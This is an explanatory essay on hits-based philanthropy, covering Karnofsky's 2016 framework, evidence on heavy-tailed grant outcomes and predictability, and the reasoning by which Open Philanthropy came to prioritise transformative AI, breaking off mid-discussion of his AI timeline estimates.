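# Hits-based giving and advanced AI: funding a cause for its largest possible impact

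## What hits-based giving is

Hits-based giving is a way of choosing philanthropic grants in which the funder backs projects that will probably fail, because a few very large successes, the "hits", may do enough good to make up for all the failures. Many venture capital firms invest in the same way. Most of the companies they back may return nothing, and one enormous success pays for the rest. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the American funder Open Philanthropy, named the approach in April 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence one of its main priorities. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

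Hits-based giving relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Hits-based giving*, an essay that Open Philanthropy published on 4 April 2016, Karnofsky explained the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths.

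- Sure grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- Risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

A funder who goes by expected value alone has no reason to prefer either a safe grant or a risky one when their expected values are equal. Karnofsky therefore said that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. He also suspected that the best philanthropy would often be risky, and cited risky projects that donors had funded, such as the development of the contraceptive pill and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution.

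In a 2018 interview he described a set of ten such grants as nine miserable failures and one huge hit. One hit in ten is only the average. Ten independent grants with a 10% chance each will produce no hit about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and thirty will produce none about 4% of the time. The approach therefore suits a funder with enough money to make many grants and enough patience to continue through a series of failures.

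### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky came to this view after years of a very different kind of giving. He and Elie Hassenfeld were colleagues at a hedge fund who wanted their own donations to help as many people as possible. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that he and Hassenfeld could find no source that compared ways of helping people in Africa, such as clean water, sanitation and bed nets against malaria, and that some of the charities they asked were hostile to the question. In 2007 the two left the fund and started GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for a small number of programmes with good evidence and a low cost per life saved or improved, and publishes its research for free.

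GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) lists four criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency, and room for more funding, which means that the charity can put additional money to good use. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. A risky grant has to compete with that. (The two imaginary grants, at $2,000 per death prevented, would both beat it.)

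A few years after GiveWell began, its founders met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who had the same question and billions of dollars to give away. GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, started a joint project in 2011, first called GiveWell Labs. It grew into Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, to signal that it now works with many donors besides Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

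Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had, in some ways, "opposite philosophies". GiveWell wanted proven programmes whose whole case it could set out online, while Open Philanthropy wanted bold, long-term work that an outsider might need extensive discussion, expertise and trust to understand. The difference partly reflects their audiences. A person giving a few hundred dollars needs an argument that is easy to check, whereas a donor with billions can hire specialists and question them for years. The contrast has since softened, and 71% of the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025 went to programmes beyond its four Top Charities.

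### The rules Karnofsky dropped, and the ones he kept

According to the 2016 essay, an ordinary rule of careful decision-making is wrong for hits-based giving if it would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable. The same rule may still be sound elsewhere.

Karnofsky dropped the requirement for strong evidence. Gathering good evidence takes money and sustained effort, so an idea that already has it has usually had other funders, and a new funder adds less. Some work, such as scientific research or attempts to change policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts results. Without strong evidence, a funder can seldom justify a high estimate of the chance of success, so he also dropped the requirement that success be likely.

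He refused to defer to expert consensus, because helping to change expert opinion on an important topic is a good candidate for a hit. But if no experienced person in a field shared Open Philanthropy's view, he would take that as a bad sign. Where experts disagreed, he wanted staff to learn enough to take a side.

Open Philanthropy also dropped the requirement for full written justification. Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid grants they expected to have trouble defending publicly, especially when the case rested on scattered information that was hard to summarise. Staff therefore argued for a grant in an internal paper, and other people wrote a public version only after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

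Two further exemptions look more dangerous. Karnofsky would not go to great lengths to avoid controversy or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He and many of his staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and he shared a house with friends from it. He argued that if he barred friends from advising him or asking for money, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and perhaps one of the few projects that would account for most of the impact. As safeguards, he proposed disclosing the connection to decision-makers, seeking out the best counter-arguments, and asking colleagues who have no such ties. But he accepted that some grants would still have strong support among his friends and little support elsewhere.

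Dropping these rules doesn't help a funder tell a hit from a mistake, because a worthless project can also lack evidence, annoy experts and appeal mainly to the funder's own circle. Karnofsky offered a second set of principles for telling them apart, but admitted that he knew too little about the donors behind past hits to say much with confidence.

Deep knowledge of the field matters most. If a funder with a shallow understanding backs an obviously exciting project, another funder is probably already supporting it. If nobody else has funded it, they may have had good reasons to decline. Only someone who knows the field, its people and its other funders can tell an overlooked idea from one that others rejected for good reason, which is why Open Philanthropy hired specialists and tried to build trust with them.

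Karnofsky also wanted few decision-makers. He thought a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. Grants at that time needed approval from him and from Tuna, but in the long term he aimed to leave the strategy for each cause largely to the one person who knew it best. For the same reason, he preferred supporting strong leaders with few or no conditions to paying unremarkable organisations to carry out a plan of his own. He also thought a funder should consider the best and worst that a project could plausibly bring about, and be open about its doubts. Even if a public write-up doesn't persuade readers, it should give them the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what they could do to reach a firm view of their own.

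Karnofsky recognized that hits-based giving could be mistaken for arrogance, which he defined as holding overconfident views based on too little investigation. He named three differences. First, a good hits-based funder can be excited about an idea and still say how it might be wrong, while an arrogant one is certain and talks that way, perhaps implying that work on other causes is unimportant. Second, a good funder works hard to understand the case against its own ideas instead of jumping to conclusions. Third, Karnofsky ruled out deception, coercion and other breaches of common-sense morality, however large the hoped-for benefit, because people convinced of unusual ideas have done great harm by thinking that the ends justified the means.

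Outsiders can observe whether a funder meets at least some of these standards of conduct, but the standards are a weaker guide to whether the funder is right. A group of friends can state its doubts, read its critics, behave decently and still share a mistaken assumption. Karnofsky conceded that the risk of being overconfident and underinformed would remain however hard his staff tried.

### What has changed since 2016

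The funder has since rewritten the essay. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, still calls the two imaginary grants equally promising, but warns that real estimates are uncertain and that the funder suspects its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic". Failed bets can also have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to choose the safer grant even when the riskier one has the higher estimated expected value.

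That concession is substantial because the imaginary case stipulates the 10% chance, while in a real case someone has to estimate it. If the true chance is 6%, the risky grant prevents 300 deaths on average, and the sure grant is better.

Other changes have been in the same direction. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that a small number of successes would have to compensate for a large number of failures. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It looks for people with strong track records and declines projects when it is unsure what success would look like. Staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. The passage on conflicts of interest is gone. Berger once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks that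 high-impact grants exist at every level of risk.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A funder has to choose problems before choosing grants, and Open Philanthropy considered the choice of problems more important. It chose problems using three tests, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness.

Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, how deeply it affects them, and how much good a major breakthrough could do. Neglectedness is how little attention and money others give the problem. Tractability is how much progress additional funding can produce.

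Lead poisoning shows how the tests combine. One of the funder's pages puts the deaths at more than 1.5 million a year and its 2025 announcement puts them at around 1 million, but the problem is important by either figure. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, about a hundredth of what malaria or tuberculosis received. Progress also looked possible. After researchers found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019 and the authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

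All three tests require judgment. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a cause may lack money because other funders have looked at it and know something that the newcomer does not. Tractability is hard to predict. Campaigns to loosen American zoning laws had failed repeatedly before Open Philanthropy began to fund them, but they have since won major reforms in California and New York. Partly because of such surprises, Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more. This shift favours very large problems, including those where nobody yet knows quite what to do.

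### Transformative AI and the calculation behind the bet

Advanced AI entered Open Philanthropy's plans as a problem of that kind. To say how important it might be, the funder first had to say what sort of AI it had in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition followed, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

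- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

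The definition concerns effects on the world, so it does not require consciousness or the full range of human abilities. It covers both good and bad transitions. The worst would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A funder can estimate the value of trying to prevent such an outcome by multiplying, as it would for a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives a simplified example of a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Regulatory bodies must validate the scanner, national regulators must use it, and its use must then reduce the lead in paint on the market. The funder multiplied its best guesses for these steps and expected the project to cut the global burden of lead by 0.16%, which it valued at about 23,000 years of healthy life. The grant would therefore cost roughly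 $15 per year of healthy life, below the funder's usual limit of about $50.

For a grant aimed at an extreme outcome, the same reasoning takes this form:

**expected good = probability of the extreme outcome × its size × the change the grant makes**

Here the change is the fraction by which the grant lowers the probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a $1 million grant would reduce that chance by one part in a million. The grant then prevents 0.1 × 8 billion × 0.000001 = 800 deaths in expectation, more than the 500 for the sure grant. If the reduction is one part in ten million, it prevents only 80 deaths in expectation.

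## Why a few grants may do most of the good

Karnofsky's two imaginary grants have the same expected value, so they give a funder no reason to seek out risk. The case for looking for hits also depends on the value of real grants having a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that rare extreme values make up a large share of the total. Wealth is distributed this way. In a crowd of a thousand people, a single billionaire may own more than the other 999 put together. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so even the tallest person accounts for almost none of the crowd's combined height.

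### The mathematics of heavy tails

Two standard distributions fit most of the data on this subject. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an outcome exceeds a value x falls in proportion to x^(−a), so a smaller a means a heavier tail. When a is above 1, the top fraction q of outcomes holds this share of the total:

**share of the top q = q^(1 − 1/a)**

With a = 1.16, the top 20% hold 0.2^0.138, or 80%, which is the familiar 80/20 pattern. The top 1% alone hold 53%.

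When a is 1 or less, the formula breaks down because the mean is infinite. As a funder made more grants, the average good per grant would tend to rise without limit. The funder could not rank two such grants by expected value, because both values would be infinite. The good a real grant can do presumably has a ceiling, which makes the mean finite, but with such a heavy tail, the mean would depend largely on the ceiling someone chose.

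In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. This shape tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together, as they often do in determining the value of a grant, including the lead scanner. Sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, measures the spread. With a sigma of 2, the top 1% of outcomes account for about 37% of the total, and the mean is 7.4 times the median. About 84% of outcomes fall below the mean, so a funder whose grants followed this curve would see most of them do worse than average without having chosen badly.

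| Distribution | Share held by the top 20% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 2 | 45% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.3 | 69% | 35% |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 | 80% | 53% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 1 | 56% | 9% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 2 | 88% | 37% |

### Investments, inventions and development projects

Venture capital has the best records. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) used a commercial database to trace American startups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and that 6% produced about half of the gross return. The researchers had to assume many of the final values because the database lacked them, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions.

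AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, analysed a newer sample of 1,808 early-stage investments made through it, using values up to June 2019. The returns on the profitable ones fitted a Pareto distribution with an a of about 1.3. (AngelList reports 2.3 because it defines the exponent differently.) A lognormal curve fitted returns up to about tenfold, but under that curve the platform's best investment, which returned over a hundredfold, would have been virtually impossible. AngelList has a commercial interest in the subject, and many of the returns were paper valuations.

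Returns on inventions also seem to be concentrated in a few successes. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% in each set brought in between 48% and 93% of its returns, depending on the set. Two of the sets, which Scherer et al. describe in a related paper, cover the estimated profits on drugs that reached the American market, 98 in the 1970s and 66 between 1980 and 1984.

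However, profit is a poor measure of social good, and a philanthropist has no share to sell, so their contribution to a success is open to dispute. Funds that back new ideas in poor countries offer a closer comparison. Duflo and Kremer (2023) estimate that Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the American aid agency USAID, produced at least $17 of social benefit per dollar from the investments of its first two years. They add in the Khaleej Times that nine of the 41 innovations each reached more than a million people, and that they could put a dollar value on five of those nine. The Center for Global Development notes that Kremer co-founded the fund, so the estimate is not independent.

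The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* estimates that five of the fund's 38 early investments created $1.68 billion in net social benefits between 2015 and 2022. The fund credits itself with $582 million of that, about a third, and compares this with the costs of the whole portfolio. This is a cautious way to show that a portfolio's benefits exceeded its costs, but it can't show how concentrated the benefits were, because it counts the benefits of the other 33 investments as zero.

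### Health programmes, and how much of the spread is noise

The figures that did most to persuade effective altruists come from global health. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) compares 108 health interventions, using estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006). It measures health losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years of life lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. The interventions averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. If a donor funded all 108 equally, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefit.

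80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Across the main datasets, which cover health, education, American social policy and climate change, the top 2.5% of interventions were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median, and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The mean is usually the fairer comparison, since a donor choosing at random would get the mean on average.

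Some of these ratios are based on very little data. The largest, 220 times the median, comes from 41 education programmes in poorer countries, so the top 2.5% is a single programme. Narrower collections also show much less spread. Among 19 ways of getting Americans to vote, the best was only 3.2 times as cost-effective as the median.

Measurement error exaggerates all of these differences. Each estimate combines the true effect with some error, and the interventions at the top of a list are disproportionately those whose effects were overestimated. The 2006 data put insecticide-treated bednets at 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell's much more thorough estimates implied about 6, 15 times lower. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to error in the original figure, and part of it to donors having already funded the best opportunities.

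By a rough calculation, error could about double the share of the good that the top 1% appears to do. The 2006 health data have a sigma of about 2.2, and in a lognormal distribution with that spread, the top 1% would hold about 45% of the total. If independent errors account for half of the variance of the logarithms, the true sigma is about 1.6. The tail is still heavy, but the share of the top 1% falls to about 22%.

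After weighing such corrections, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, probably near the lower end. It then widens the range again by a factor of 2 to 10 to allow for work that trials can't measure, such as research and lobbying. That step matters most for hits-based giving but has the least evidence to support it, since by definition no dataset covers those interventions.

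### What a funder can see in advance

Even a perfectly measured spread of outcomes may be useless for choosing grants. Suppose 1,000 people buy lottery tickets, and one wins a fortune while the rest win nothing. Before the draw, every ticket had the same expected value, so studying the tickets would not have helped anyone choose.

A few grants can do most of the good even if nobody could have told beforehand which ones would. Imagine 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths. If only one succeeds, it will have done all the good in the portfolio, but each project had the same expected value of 1,000 deaths prevented, so a funder could have chosen among them at random. Suppose instead that the funder can tell that ten of the projects have a 5% chance. Each of those ten would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, and choosing them over the rest multiplies the expected impact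 of the money by five or more. Trying to pick winners is justified only when somebody can detect such differences beforehand. If a few projects will do most of the good but nobody can tell which, that is a reason to fund many projects cheaply.

Evidence suggests that experts are poor at detecting such differences. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave to startups when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, so the partners could hardly tell which of the companies they backed would become very successful and which would fail. The figure understates their ability to avoid bad investments, because they had already turned away the startups they liked least.

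Scientific grants have had similar results. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews the research, including a study of 6,873 grants from the American heart institute. Reviewers' rankings in that study scored 0.52 at distinguishing grants that led to a top-decile paper from the rest, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. But Williams, in *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*, reports a 2015 analysis in which the proposals that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored best produced the most papers, citations and patents. Both findings may be right, because reviewers' scores can be somewhat informative on average and still be poor at identifying extreme successes.

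Large funders don't seem to be much better at choosing topics. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) examined emerging topics that already appeared in big funders' grants and counted how many became what it calls champions. Topics backed by four large funders did so at between 1.03 times (NIH) and 1.34 times (the European Commission) the rate for all the topics. The comparison tracks topics, not the results of particular grants, and a funder as broad as NIH will inevitably back a bit of everything.

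Wang's own experiment is relevant to Karnofsky's preference for one well-informed enthusiast over a committee's compromise. Some funders now give each reviewer a "golden ticket", which can fund a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Wang simulated this with 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Choosing papers by one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm worked about as well as a lottery, while choosing those with the best average score did better, by 7.75 percentile points of later citations.

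That is evidence against trusting enthusiasm, but weaker evidence against hits-based giving. A hits-based funder wants to find the few papers with the most impact, and the most cited paper of the decade has barely a higher citation percentile than one at the 99th. A conference reviewer is also not much like a specialist who has spent years learning a field and its people.

### The famous hits

Philanthropy has no equivalent of the venture capital database, so advocates of hits-based giving rely on historical examples. Open Philanthropy cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the work behind the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving has since added the March of Dimes, which funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scepticism among scientists.

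Credit for each of these is shared. The Green Revolution also needed the Ford Foundation, the governments of Mexico, India and Pakistan, and farmers who paid for fertiliser and irrigation. The drug company Searle supplied the hormone in the pill and brought it to market. Salk's vaccine depended on a way of growing poliovirus that John Enders and his colleagues had discovered, and Albert Sabin's rival vaccine followed within about seven years. A funder's impact is the difference its money made, which may be that a breakthrough came some years earlier.

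Admirers credit the Green Revolution with saving a billion people from starvation. If Rockefeller's money was responsible for only 1% of that, it still saved 10 million lives, and a donor paying $5,000 per life would need $50 billion to match it. The billion is a popular figure, not a careful estimate, but the comparison would hold even if it were several times too high.

Survivorship bias is harder to deal with. People write books about the philanthropists who changed the world and forget those who tried and failed, so you can't tell from a list of successes how many failures each one has to make up for. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but replied that his examples did not come from a huge pool, because before their famous gifts the donors would probably all have appeared on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

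The reply helps if it is true, because one enormous success among a few dozen major donors would be a good rate. But Karnofsky didn't provide the lists, and even a few donors could have made many grants. Neither version of the essay gives the odds that anyone assigned to these projects beforehand. The history therefore shows that hits happen and can be enormous, but not how often they happen.

Science has the same gap. *Below the Surface* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that research funders don't know how often their grants fail, a figure any venture investor takes for granted, because nobody involved in a grant has an interest in reporting that it failed.

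### Does tolerating failure produce more breakthroughs?

A funder that can't predict hits might still make them more common by letting people take risks. The best-known test of this idea is Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's 2011 study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research. HHMI supports scientists instead of specific projects. It reviews them leniently at first, renews more than 80% of appointments, and gives scientists it drops two years of funding to wind down. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, are usually for defined projects and stop at once if they aren't renewed.

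According to MIT News, the study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared their work up to 2006 with that of NIH-funded scientists, including 393 winners of early-career prizes. After statistical adjustment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. We would expect both more hits and more flops if the HHMI scientists took more risks.

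But HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding. Nintil, a blog on science and its institutions, notes that the HHMI scientists had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. That is a much smaller change than 96%, although career totals include the earlier papers, which dilutes any effect of the award. Because the awards weren't randomly assigned, the study's adjustments may not have removed the head start. HHMI's money also came with more freedom and a longer horizon, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

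Most of the more recent research is about whether ordinary funders discourage risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 renewal cycles of NIH's main research grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists moved from their previous work and how extreme their results were. By all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes how selection at the European Research Council also penalised risky proposals. Winning a grant there led early-career scientists to take more risks, but not senior ones.

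These studies support Karnofsky's suspicion that other funders neglect risky work, but they don't establish whether funding more of it would yield more breakthroughs per dollar. In 2026, Wang still named the HHMI study as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can do this. Because it is a single observational study of 73 exceptional scientists, it is weak evidence for a general policy.

### How many grants it takes

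If each grant independently has a probability p of being a hit, the chance that n grants produce none is (1 − p)^n. At a 10% hit rate, a funder needs 22 grants to bring that chance below 10%. At 1% it needs 230, and at 0.1% about 2,300.

A funder would do well if 10% of its grants were hits. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* quotes a review of 90 American education programmes tested in randomised trials, about 90% of which had weak or no positive effects. The other 10% worked, but few of them can have been hits in Karnofsky's sense.

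The arithmetic also makes the funder's prospects look better than they are, for two reasons. First, it counts all hits as equal, when in a heavy-tailed distribution one hit may be worth a hundred others. AngelList drew random portfolios of ten from its investments and found that about two-thirds did worse, before fees, than an equal stake in every investment, because most of them missed the few largest successes. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even large numbers of projects leave substantial variability that no portfolio strategy can remove. Second, the arithmetic assumes that the grants are independent, and they may not be. If 22 projects all rest on the same mistaken premise, they will fail together.

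Rare hits make it hard to learn from results. A funder might think its hit rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After 22 grants without a hit, it should put the chance of the higher rate at about 11%. If the choice is instead between 1% and 0.1%, the same 22 failures lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 45%, and it would take about 230 failures to lower it to 11%. A team that makes 20 grants a year would need more than eleven years to make that many. A grant for basic research may take decades more to show its worth, and until then a sound strategy can have the same record as a hopeless one.

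Funders can sometimes pay for a test before deciding whether to fund a project. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose a preliminary test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project's expected value would be $1,000, or $890 more than it costs. The test has a one in ten chance of leading to that gain, so it is worth buying at any price below $89. Venture capitalists work this way, investing small sums at first and adding more only for the companies that do well.

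Staged funding depends on informative early results, and it conflicts with the HHMI approach. Nintil discusses a 2015 mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. The model assumes a fixed supply of projects, but scientists choose what to propose, and few will propose a ten-year project to a funder that is likely to judge it after two years.

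## Ranking causes by their best plausible case: the 2016 argument for AI

A funder that may wait decades for results has to choose its causes before seeing any. In principle it should compare their expected values, but nobody knows the probabilities for most speculative causes. Karnofsky proposed a shortcut in April 2016 and made the case for advanced AI in similar terms the following month.

### The best-and-worst-case rule

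Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving that a funder would ideally assign a probability to every imaginable outcome. When a funder can't do this, he suggested asking how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. He called these the best and worst plausible cases.

The funder uses the worst case to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counter-arguments before going ahead. It uses the best case as a proxy for importance, which is largely how Open Philanthropy had judged importance until then. For example, it had considered US policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year if they happened.

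Karnofsky had two reasons for focusing so much on the best case. Goals that look almost impossible at first often turn out to be achievable, so early guesses at the odds may be too low. And if successes are rare whatever a funder does, the size of each one matters a great deal.

Karnofsky complements this approach by refusing to keep any rule that would discourage the biggest hits. This stops a funder from excluding huge successes in advance, but gives no reason to think a particular project will be one.

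### When the ranking goes wrong

Suppose that each cause either achieves its best case or achieves nothing. Its expected value is then its probability of success, p, multiplied by its payoff, V. Cause A has a higher expected value than cause B when:

**V(A) / V(B) > p(B) / p(A)**

Someone who ranks causes by their best case compares only the payoffs. The ranking is still correct if the higher-ranked cause's advantage in payoff is greater than its disadvantage in probability. If payoffs differ by a factor of 1,000 and probabilities by no more than a factor of 10, a funder can ignore the probabilities. When probabilities differ more than payoffs do, the ranking can reverse.

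| Cause | Payoff if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Y | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Z | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

X and Y have the same best case, which is a thousand times better than Z's. X deserves to rank above Z, but Y is 100,000 times less likely to succeed than Z, so it is worth only a hundredth as much.

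Such reversals may be common, since larger goals are often harder to reach. Eradicating a disease, for example, is harder than controlling it in one district. If the chance of success were inversely proportional to the payoff, every cause would have the same expected value, and a funder could not use the best case to choose between them. If the chance fell faster than that, ranking by best case would put the causes with the lowest expected value first.

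Most causes can also have outcomes between complete success and complete failure. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a post from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary invention called the metawidget:

- There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets can't exist, in which case the return is 0.
- There is a 50% chance that they have a modest use, such as repairing printers, with a return of 1. This contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected value.
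- There is a 0.01% chance that they do something extraordinary, such as curing lung cancer, with a return of 100. This contributes 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

The modest outcome contributes 50 times as much to the expected value as the extreme one. A funder that ranked causes by their best case would choose metawidgets, with an expected value of 0.51, over a project with a 10% chance of returning 10, which has an expected value of 1.

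Favourable evidence may not change this much. In the post's example, an analysis gives the true answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three possible answers at random. An estimated return of 100 is then four times as likely if metawidgets really are extraordinary (a 2/3 chance) as if they aren't (1/6). This moves the ratio of the modest outcome's contribution to the extreme one's only from 50:1 to 50:4. The extreme outcome would contribute more than the modest one only after three independent analyses had all given 100, which would bring the ratio to 50:64.

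The example explains Karnofsky's 2011 warning to donors about speculative estimates. But the post then argues that the warning doesn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk. The example assumes from the start that a huge return is nearly impossible, and according to the post, there is no good reason to assume this about efforts to prevent human extinction.

A funder can also go wrong by considering only a project's best case. A project with a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 has an impressive best case but an expected value of zero. Karnofsky used the worst case to decide how carefully to proceed, but he didn't explain how to weigh it against the best case.

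### Imaginable and plausible

Karnofsky used two different standards for an extreme outcome. In his essay on hits-based giving, he recommends considering the best *plausible* case, while in his background essay on AI, published on 6 May 2016, he recommends asking of any cause, "What's the highest imaginable impact here?" People can imagine an impact of any size, so if a funder ranked causes by their highest imaginable impact, an advocate could always win by describing something bigger.

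Ranking causes by their best plausible case still requires a rough estimate of probability. A funder that calls an outcome plausible has judged that its chance is above some minimum, even if nobody has written the minimum down. This judgement excludes the wildest stories.

To keep his imagination in check, Karnofsky asked in the AI essay whether a development in a given field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought the answer would usually be no, even for most issues Open Philanthropy worked on. For AI he thought it was yes, and he then gave a minimum probability.

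### A floor under the probability

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would produce a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident it would produce at least 1%.

A robust lower bound on the probability can settle some comparisons without a precise estimate. If AI's probability of success is at least 10%, a rival cause can be at most ten times as likely to succeed, so its better odds can make up for at most a tenfold difference in payoff. With a 1% floor, the limit is a hundredfold difference. AI would then come out ahead even of a cause that was certain to succeed, if AI's payoff were more than 100 times as large and everything else in the calculation were equal.

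A single estimate of 10% gives no such protection, because it may be a guess that falls to 0.01% after an afternoon's reading. The floors limit how far Karnofsky could expect his own estimate to fall. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after further research. Suppose that "fairly confident" means 70% and "highly confident" means 95%, which are invented figures. Then he had a 70% chance of ending up at 10% or higher, a 25% chance of ending up between 1% and 10%, and a 5% chance of ending up below 1%. His current estimate could not be lower than:

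**(0.70 × 10%) + (0.25 × 1%) + (0.05 × 0%) = 7.25%**

A sceptic who argues for a much lower figure therefore has to dispute Karnofsky's confidence. That confidence was very open to dispute, because outsiders couldn't check most of the evidence behind it.

Karnofsky began with a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he thought most respondents had answered without much thought, and that those who took part might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also learned little from comparisons between the processing power of computers and that of the human brain.

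Karnofsky gave more weight to long discussions with the researchers Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. All three were close friends of his and fairly early in their careers. With three other researchers, they listed the core problems AI had not yet solved. Karnofsky came away thinking that the number of problems was not clearly large and that many might have overlapping solutions. He saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind recent progress in recognising images and speech, would be enough for transformative AI.

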